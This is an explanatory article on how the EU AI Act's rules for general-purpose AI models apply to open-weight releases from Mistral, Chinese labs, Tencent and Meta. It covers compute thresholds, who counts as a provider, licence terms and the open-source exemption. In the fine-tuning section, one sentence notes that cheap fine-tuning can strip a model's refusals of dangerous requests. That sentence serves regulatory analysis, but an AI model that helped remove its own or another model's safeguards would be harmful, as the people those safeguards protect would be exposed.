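# How the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to open releases from Mistral and Chinese labs

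## What does the AI Act require of general-purpose AI developers?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. How strict the rules are depends on the use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal or no risk. Chapter V instead covers the models that these products are built on. It applies to the companies that train large language models and image generators, whether they sell access to a model or publish it for anyone to download. Well-known downloadable models come from Mistral, a French company, and from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

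The Act gives general-purpose models their own chapter, Chapter V, largely because other firms can build one model into many products. Those firms also have duties under the Act, which they cannot meet without knowing what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main official commentary on the chapter, add that developers often train on material that may be protected by copyright, and that the most advanced models may pose risks large enough to affect the whole EU market.

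### Which models and which developers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, so publishing a model for free does not remove it from the Act's chapter on these models. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. *General-purpose AI models*, an explanation from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a contrasting example of a specialised model, one that identifies faulty components on a production line.

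"Significant generality" is hard to measure, and the Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply themselves, so its Guidelines set an indicative criterion. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. The Commission preferred a compute threshold to separate limits on model size and training data because compute rises with both. Training a model with one billion parameters, a figure taken from the Act's preamble, on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP.

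The training compute of a "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, is approximately 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The European Commission's worked examples include two unnamed models on either side of the 10^23 FLOP criterion. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the criterion. The other has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above it. Both models are tiny by current standards. A dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would come to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about sixty times the criterion, so it is hard to see how any recent large language model could be too small to meet the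 definition.

The Commission allows for the criterion being wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and has left open the possibility of switching to benchmarks later.

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can happen through a download or a paid online service. People who adapt someone else's model seldom become providers. In the Commission's reading, they do so only if the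 adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then they need to document only their changes. This matters for downloadable models, which anyone can retrain.

### Open weights and open source

A model's weights are its learned parameters. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or retrain the model without the developer's involvement. "Open weights" means only that the weights have been published. The licence that comes with them may allow any use, or it may forbid commercial use.

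Under the Act, "open source" is a narrower category than "open weights". A free and open-source licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, including modified versions of it, so weights released under a research-only licence do not qualify. This matters because only open-source releases can be exempt from some of the duties below, and only if they also meet conditions about payment and about what else the developer publishes. The developer does not have to publish the training data to meet those conditions. The European Commission acknowledges that an open-source release may reveal little about the data or about how the developer dealt with copyright.

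### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four obligations, two of which concern documentation. The provider must keep technical documentation ready to give the authorities on request, covering such things as the model's architecture, training, testing, compute and energy use. It must also prepare separate documents for companies that want to build the model into their own products, and offer them without waiting for a request. These documents cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its data.

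The other two tasks concern training data. A provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the Commission. Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before they place a model on the market. This is a person or firm inside the EU who deals with the authorities on the provider's behalf.

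The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), removes both documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The reasoning is that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use makes the model itself fairly transparent but doesn't disclose what it was trained on.

The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the criterion for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The dense 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier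 example would exceed the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

Providers in this tier must notify the Commission within two weeks of their model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft. Providers of open-source models in this tier have the same duties, and must also meet those from which they were previously exempt.

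| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, qualifying open-source release | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities (Art. 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model (Art. 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-content summary (Art. 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
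| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere (Art. 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission (Art. 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |

### The AI Office, the Guidelines and the Code

Only the Commission enforces Chapter V, and it does so through its AI Office. National regulators police many of the AI systems on their own markets, but they cannot enforce Chapter V's duties against model developers. If they need information about a model, they can ask the AI Office to request it for them.

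Three texts set out what a provider should do, and they differ in legal force. The Act is binding law, while the Guidelines are non-binding, and the European Commission states in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider who thinks the 10^23 criterion or the reading of "open source" is mistaken could argue the point before the Court and might win. The Guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. Until the Court rules on a question, a cautious provider will plan around the Commission's answer.

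The third text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, usually called "the Code". It is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code sets out concrete measures for meeting the duties that the Guidelines explain. A provider who signs and follows it can demonstrate compliance straightforwardly, and the Commission will focus its supervision on whether the provider keeps to the Code. A provider who opts out of a chapter loses that advantage for the duties the chapter covers.

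Signing the Code does not give a provider a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, can do that, and the Code is a stopgap until they exist. Companies that refuse to sign have the same duties under the Act. The Commission expects them to show by other means how they comply, for instance by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

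### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties in Chapter V applied only from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them with fines or other measures until 2 August 2026. For the year in between, it promised to treat signatories of the Code who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, recalls the supervision of that period as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office sent those requests, its first formal ones, on 24 August 2026.

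Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The deadline depends on when each model was released, so a company that released one language model in the EU in January 2025 has until August 2027 to comply for that model, even if it released another in October 2025 that had to comply from its release. For the older models, the European Commission does not require providers to retrain a model or make it unlearn material where they cannot undo what they did in the past. It also does not require information about training data that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover. The provider must use its copyright policy and training-content summary to disclose and justify any such gaps.

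*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the rules for developers of general-purpose models. It does not change Articles 51 to 55 or Article 111(3), so the compute threshold, both tiers of duties, the open-source exemption and the 2027 date for older models remain the same.

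The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems built on a model from the same developer or corporate group. This would normally include a chatbot that a model developer builds on its own model.

The Guidelines do not reflect the first of these changes and still describe approval by implementing act as an option. The Commission has committed to reviewing them when experience, new technology or a court ruling makes that necessary. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the text of 18 July 2025, and there has been no sign of a revised version since.

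## Does the Act cover weights uploaded from outside the EU?

DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based in Hangzhou, China, usually upload the weights of their open models to Hugging Face, an American company's public repository, where anyone in Europe can download them. A lab that does this is normally a provider under the Act, even if it has no office or customers in the EU.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Free downloads count, because the European Commission lists the first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository as an example of placing a model on the market. In another of the Commission's examples, a company that develops a model and uploads it to a site hosted by another company is the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not take on Chapter V's duties for models that other companies put on its site.

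Besides uploading its weights, a developer can place a model on the market by offering it through a paid online service, a web chatbot or a mobile app, or by copying it onto a customer's own servers. A lab whose chatbot is open to Europeans would therefore still be a provider if it took its weights off Hugging Face. The Commission also includes models that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns AI companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

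A lab could object that it released its weights worldwide and never aimed them at Europe. EU rules on selling goods online make a similar distinction. An offer counts as made in the EU only if the seller directs its activities there, and it is not enough that Europeans can open the website. The Commission's example is an upload "for direct download on the Union market", but the Commission does not explain in its Guidelines how a lab would show that a worldwide release was not meant for Europeans.

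But the objection looks weak for most well-known Chinese releases. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use "without geographic restrictions", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Some labs also have European business partners. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese-language article on European demand for Chinese models, describes how Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud division and is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3, according to the same article.

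### What counts as a commercial activity

A developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". This condition excludes some releases, but a release is not excluded just because it is free, since companies also give weights away for business reasons, such as to attract customers to their paid services.

The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, for the general meaning of placing on the market. Under the guide, commercial activity means supplying goods in a business-related context, which normally excludes occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists. A non-profit can still be engaged in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. So a university group that publishes one model alongside a paper is probably not a provider, but a non-profit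 institute that regularly releases models for companies to build on might be.

The consultation draft of the European Commission's Guidelines set the compute criterion for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), and the final version raised it to 10^23. In a footnote, the Commission explains that several of its original reference models used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. It considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Commission gave this as a reason for moving the threshold and did not rule that academic models are exempt, so a university that trains a large model and releases it for general use can't rely on the footnote for an exemption with much confidence.

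None of this helps DeepSeek or Alibaba, which sell access to their models as well as publishing weights. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping doesn't help them either, because it ends once a model is on the market.

### European products built on models released elsewhere

If the developer of a general-purpose model first supplied it in the EU, and a European company builds a product on it, the developer is the provider of the model and the company may be the provider of the finished AI system. The two roles carry different duties. On this reading, Alibaba has the model duties for the Qwen models in Siemens's software, and Siemens has whatever duties apply to the software.

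A developer might release a model only outside the EU, say on a Chinese repository for Chinese customers, and another company might then build it into a product and sell that product in Europe. The European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the product is. The original developer is still the model's provider, even though it did nothing in Europe and may not know that the product exists. The developer can avoid this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", distribution and use of the model on the EU market, including its integration into products intended for that market. The company that integrates the model and sells the product then becomes the model's provider.

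The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to have to comply with the Act. Without a rule like this, a developer could avoid the Act by having someone else place its model on the EU market. But the rule doesn't closely match the wording of Article 3. Under Article 3(3), a provider both develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the market. A Chinese lab that never supplied anything in Europe has arguably only developed a model, and a European integrator that used a finished model has only placed one on the market. Either could ask the Court of Justice to reject the Commission's reading.

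An integrator in this position would also find the duties hard to carry out. It would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content for a model that someone else trained, on data the integrator has probably never seen. Without the developer's help, it probably could not write an adequate summary. The Commission limits the duties of companies that modify a model to the modification, but sets no similar limit for integrators.

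### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers have written exclusions of this kind into their licences. The clearest come from Tencent, the Chinese technology company behind the Hunyuan models. The licence for its image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0, released in September 2025, opens with a notice that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (in capitals in the original; Tencent, 2025). It grants rights only within a "Territory" that excludes those places. Clause 5(c) forbids use of the model or its output outside the Territory and describes any such use as "unlicensed and unauthorized under this Agreement". Tencent also used its Hunyuan community licence for text models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists Hunyuan-7B, from July 2025, under that licence.

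Meta's exclusion is narrower. The usage policy for Llama 4 withholds rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from anyone who is "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in," the EU, but exempts end users of products that contain the models. The policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 have the same clause. It does not affect text-only models. When a user asked on Hugging Face whether it covered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, Meta replied that this model was text only (ptrdvn, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). The exclusion had little to do with the AI Act. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta's stated concern in 2024 was EU privacy law.

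Under the Commission's test, these two clauses probably have opposite effects. Tencent rules out every use in the EU, so a company that put Hunyuan Image 3.0 into a European product would become the model's provider and would also be using it without a licence. If Tencent gave the company separate permission for Europe, Tencent would be supplying the model for use on the EU market and would presumably become the provider again. A law-abiding company is therefore unlikely to take on the provider's duties this way, and most cannot use the model because of the exclusion.

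Meta, by contrast, lets companies based outside the EU sell products containing its multimodal Llama models to European customers, and lets developers in those companies' EU offices work on them, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The Commission requires an exclusion to cover, among other things, integration into products for the EU market, and Meta's does not. If a Californian company sells software built on Llama 4 in Germany, Meta is therefore probably still the provider of the model.

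It is also unclear whether licence wording is enough when Europeans can still download the files. Meta backed up its Llama 3.2 clause with a technical barrier. Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the model pages on Hugging Face carried a notice saying Meta had disallowed access from the EU. The Commission requires a clear exclusion but does not specify a method. A developer that blocks European downloads has a better case than one that relies on a licence clause alone, because the Commission lists an open download as an example of placing a model on the market.

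Both companies have since released models without such exclusions. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* page shows that the company published a preview of its language model Hy3 in April 2026 under its own community licence. In July it released the full version under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits, and announced that developers worldwide could download and use it. A European user thanked the company on the Tencent model page for "removing the EU license blocks". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. These changes make the models easier for Europeans to use, but also remove any argument that the developers kept them out of the EU.

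### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune open models, which means training them further on their own data. Under the Act's preamble, a modified model can be a new model, but the preamble does not specify how large the change must be. The European Commission regards a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

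For an original trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a dense model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, and retraining all of its parameters on d new tokens takes about 6 × P × d. The ratio is d/D regardless of the model's size, so the company crosses the limit when its new data exceeds a third of the original data. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is about 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, already a large collection of documents, uses about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP and would have to do 5,000 times as much to reach the limit.

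The Commission made the limit relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed limit, the company with the large model would have counted as making a bigger change.

If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold in the rules. That threshold is 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk.

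| Original model | Original training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ordinary | Unknown, cannot be estimated | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| With systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| With systemic risk | Unknown, cannot be estimated | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model can face a much lower limit. For the ordinary model in the table, the limit falls by a factor of 33, from about 5 trillion tokens to about 150 billion. That is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires, but a company that wanted to make a model much better at Finnish or Polish might train it on 200 billion tokens. This would take about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the fallback limit but only 4% of the limit that applies if the company knows the original figure.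 Estimating that figure requires the number of parameters, which anyone with the weights can count, and the number of training tokens, which only the developer can disclose.

To use the fallback, the company also needs to know whether the original model has systemic risk, because the limit is a hundred times higher if it does. But a company that cannot estimate the original's training compute may have trouble telling whether it exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

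A modifier that crosses the limit for an ordinary model has fairly light duties, since its documentation, copyright policy and training-content summary need only cover the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original developer keeps its own duties, so both may have to comply. The duties are much heavier for a modifier of a model with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risks.

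The one-third criterion applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, whether before or after release. Even if Alibaba trains a Qwen model extensively after the main training run, the result is legally the same model. Sometimes it is unclear who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier.

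In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Although compute is a reasonable guide to how much a modification adds to a model's abilities, it is a poor guide to how much the risks change. A short, cheap round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, using far less than a third of the original compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk and makes whoever did it a provider, but it has given no example of a case where it would.

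### Using Qwen or DeepSeek in Europe

A European company that hosts a Qwen or DeepSeek model on its own servers does not normally become the model's provider, whether it uses the model internally or sells access to it. The lab has already placed the model on the market by uploading it, and the host neither developed the model nor had it developed. Putting the host's brand on the service does not change who developed the model, although the service may be an AI system to which separate duties apply.

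Quantising a model should not make the company a provider either. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. It usually needs little or no training and aims to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original. The Commission mentions quantisation only as one way developers produce variants of their own models. For anyone else the one-third criterion applies, and a company that quantises DeepSeek's weights and uploads the smaller files for others to use will be far below it.

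According to the European Commission, most fine-tuning also falls below the compute limit. But a company planning a very large training run should record how much compute it used and how it estimated the original model's compute, because a much lower limit applies if that figure is unknown and can't be estimated. It should also check whether the model has systemic risk.

The company may still have duties for what it builds. If it turns a general chatbot into a tool for sorting job applications, it may become the provider of a high-risk AI system, regardless of how little it changed the model or how much compute it used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses this separate route, in which a company that modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, but the Commission published draft guidelines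 in May 2026 on how to tell whether a system is high-risk (Mayer Brown, 2026).

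## Which open releases qualify for the open-source exemption?

A lab that uploads weights for Europeans to download is usually a provider, but it may not have all of a provider's duties. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some open-source releases from the duties to provide documentation and appoint an EU representative. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The Act's preamble adds the condition that the developer must not monetise the model.

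### What the licence must allow

A release qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence grants the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission explains what each right requires.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety or security reasons, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Meta's refusal to license its multimodal Llama models to people and companies in the EU seems to conflict with this rule. Meta is probably still the provider of those models in Europe, so it would have the full duties.

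To meet the condition on use, the developer must not rely on its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. It may require people to credit it, and to distribute the model and its derivatives only under the same or comparable terms (a requirement known as "copyleft"). Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that the Commission also accepts licences without copyleft, which let people release modified versions on proprietary terms.

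The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- limits that depend on scale, such as an extra licence above a certain number of monthly active users
- "requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases"

The Commission is more lenient about safety restrictions. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such a restriction must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular users. A licence should therefore be able to ban using the model to design chemical weapons, but not using its output to train a competing model, because the latter ban protects the developer's business and not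 the public.

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, lists acceptable-use restrictions among the terms that disqualify a licence, but notes an exception for safety. An acceptable-use policy can contain both kinds of restriction, so a lab with a long policy might have to defend it clause by clause. The Commission's test is still looser on this point than the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, which does not let a licence exclude any field of use, even a dangerous one.

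### When a free model still counts as monetised

Even if a developer charges nothing for the weights, the European Commission counts it as monetisation if users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access, or if the model does not work without a paid technical service. The Commission also counts dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and companies pay. It does the same when the developer hosts the model only on its own platform, where users pay or see paid advertisements.

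Collecting personal data in exchange for the model also counts as monetisation, unless the developer needs the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. Hugging Face lets developers ask for contact details before a download. A lab that used those details for marketing could lose the exemption.

A lab can sell optional extras such as support, plug-ins, an update system or a premium version with more features and keep the exemption, provided that people can still get and use the model freely without buying these. The guide on Hugging Face cites recital 103 of the Act, under which putting a model in an open repository is not monetisation in itself. DeepSeek can therefore charge for its online service without losing the exemption for weights it gives away. The Commission also does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation. EU law defines these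 as businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets.

### What the developer must publish

The weights, architecture information and usage information must be clear and specific enough for others to use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also cover what a company needs to build the model into a product, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

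A lab that wants people to run its model has to provide most of this information anyway. Software needs a description of the model's layers to load the weights, and labs usually publish this as a configuration file. The description of limitations is more likely to have gaps, because developers have more reason to advertise benchmark results than to explain where a model fails.

### How particular licences fare

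MIT and Apache 2.0, two of the most common licences for open models, clearly qualify. Both let people do what they like with the model as long as they keep the required notices. DeepSeek used MIT for R1 in January 2025, and Z.ai used it for GLM-5.2. Alibaba chose Apache 2.0 for its Qwen3 family in April 2025, and Mistral chose it for Mistral Small 4 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026).

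Licences that add a clause to MIT are harder to judge. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI (2025) added a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Commission objects to conditions that depend on scale, but it allows licences to require credit, and this clause requires only a form of credit. The Open Source Initiative has also approved a licence with a display requirement, the Common Public Attribution License. K2 probably qualifies, though a regulator could argue otherwise.

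Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, went further and is no longer labelled "modified MIT" (Willison, 2026). The licence text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page adds a clause for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to a model that customers can control, for example through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). Such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this limit "comically low", since almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. K3 fails the Commission's test because the clause combines a scale limit with a separate commercial licence.

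Mistral has also used the name "Modified MIT" for a licence with a large exclusion. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the coding model Devstral 2, grants no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The exclusion also applies to modified versions of the model, including those made by others. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 also lists the licence as "Modified MIT". If the terms are the same, Medium 3.5 doesn't qualify for the exemption either. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* now lists both models as deprecated.

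MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a licence in early 2025 that requires products to display "Built with MiniMax AI". Anyone who uses the model to train another one and distributes the result must also start the new model's name with "MiniMax". The display requirement is a form of attribution, but the naming requirement is more doubtful because it lets MiniMax control what other developers call their own models.

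The table applies the licence test to these and some other releases. The answers apply only to models without systemic risk, and a "yes" is correct only if the developer also meets the other two conditions.

| Licence | Example | Main restriction | Open source under the Commission's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2 | Keep the notice | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | Mistral Small 4, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3, Tencent Hy3 | Keep notices and mark changes | Yes |
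| Moonshot's modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Display the model's name in very large products | Doubtful, probably yes |
| MiniMax licence, early 2025 | An early-2025 MiniMax model | Display a credit; use "MiniMax" in names of derived models | Doubtful |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for hosting businesses above $20 million in revenue | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own terms | Doubtful; no if they keep K3's hosting clause |
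| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Mistral Large 4 | Separate licence for all hosting businesses | Probably no |
| Mistral's Modified MIT | Devstral 2 | No rights for companies above $20 million in monthly revenue | No |
| Mistral AI Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Research and non-commercial use only | No |
| Qwen licence, 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Separate licence above 100 million monthly users | No |
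| Hunyuan community licence | Hunyuan-7B | No rights in the EU | No |

A company's earlier licences don't reliably predict its next one. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 but chose a restrictive licence for Large 4, while Tencent dropped its EU exclusion. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the model's release in early November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a new licence named after it.

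### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in two stages. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview through its API and promised, in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, to release the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that three more weeks of training had by then raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 28% to 41%.

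The exemption could not have applied to Large 4 before 29 October, because it requires public weights and an open licence, and the model had neither until then. Mistral had promised to release the weights, but until it did, nobody else could modify or redistribute the model. The preview also fits the Commission's description of a monetised model, which is one that the developer charges for and hosts only on its own platform. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the preview's initial list prices as $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens.

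Mistral would struggle to argue that this preview came before the real release and so falls under the Act's exclusion for models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The public could pay to use the preview, which makes it hard to distinguish from any other paid online service, and the Commission counts offering a model through such a service as placing it on the market.

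A developer that offers a model through an API before publishing its weights therefore needs the documentation ready by the API's launch. If it later publishes the weights under a qualifying licence, the exemption presumably starts then, since Articles 53(2) and 54(6) don't require the model to have been open from the start. The developer will already have written the documents by then, so the exemption only spares it from keeping them up to date.

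The order of release matters more for a lab outside the EU, because it must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market. Interconnected reports that Kimi K3 launched only on Moonshot's own platform on 16 July 2026. The weights followed on 27 July. Even with an Apache 2.0 licence, Moonshot would have needed a representative for those eleven days if Europeans could use the platform.

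Mistral published the weights of the improved model rather than those of the version it first previewed. This probably doesn't affect whether the release qualifies for the exemption, since the Commission does not treat further training by the original developer as creating a new model.

The new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is a bigger obstacle. As KIberblick explains, it lets people use, modify, retrain and redistribute Large 4, including commercially. But any company that runs a Model as a Service business, itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for every commercial use. The definition of such a business closely resembles Moonshot's, but Mistral sets no minimum revenue, so a small European hosting company needs permission just as Amazon does. Companies can use the model internally, or build it into fixed features of their own software,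 without asking. It is unclear whether they need permission when a product lets its customers prompt the model very freely.

On the Commission's reading, Large 4 probably still does not qualify. The clause requires a particular kind of business to get a separate commercial licence, which closely matches one of the Commission's four disqualifying examples. Large 4 may also fail the monetisation test, because the Commission counts dual licensing and "comparable" arrangements as monetisation. That comparison is weaker because most companies can use Large 4 commercially for free, although hosting companies presumably have to pay.

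Large 4 loses the exemption because Mistral restricts other companies from selling hosted access to it, not because Mistral sells that access itself. Mistral charges for its API, but customers can download the weights instead, so the API is an optional service of the kind the Commission accepts. If Mistral had released the same weights under Apache 2.0 and kept the same API at the same prices, Large 4 would have met the licence and monetisation conditions from 29 October.

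Losing the exemption probably adds little work for Mistral. As a French company, it doesn't need an EU representative, so it only has to write and maintain the documentation. The *Mistral Large 3.0* page already offers documentation for its predecessor, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. A Chinese lab that lost the exemption for a model under the same licence would also need a representative in the EU.

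### The duties that remain

The exemption frees providers of qualifying models from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. The European Commission justifies this by the transparency of open releases and their contribution to research and economic growth.

Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The policy must cover opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, so site owners who opt out have the same protection whether the model is open or closed.

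The Commission released a three-part template for the summary in July 2025. The first part identifies the developer and the model, and gives the types of training data and their approximate size. For text, the developer chooses one of three bands: less than a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A company planning a large fine-tuning run would often need a more exact figure to estimate the original model's training compute, but the developer doesn't have to include one in the summary.

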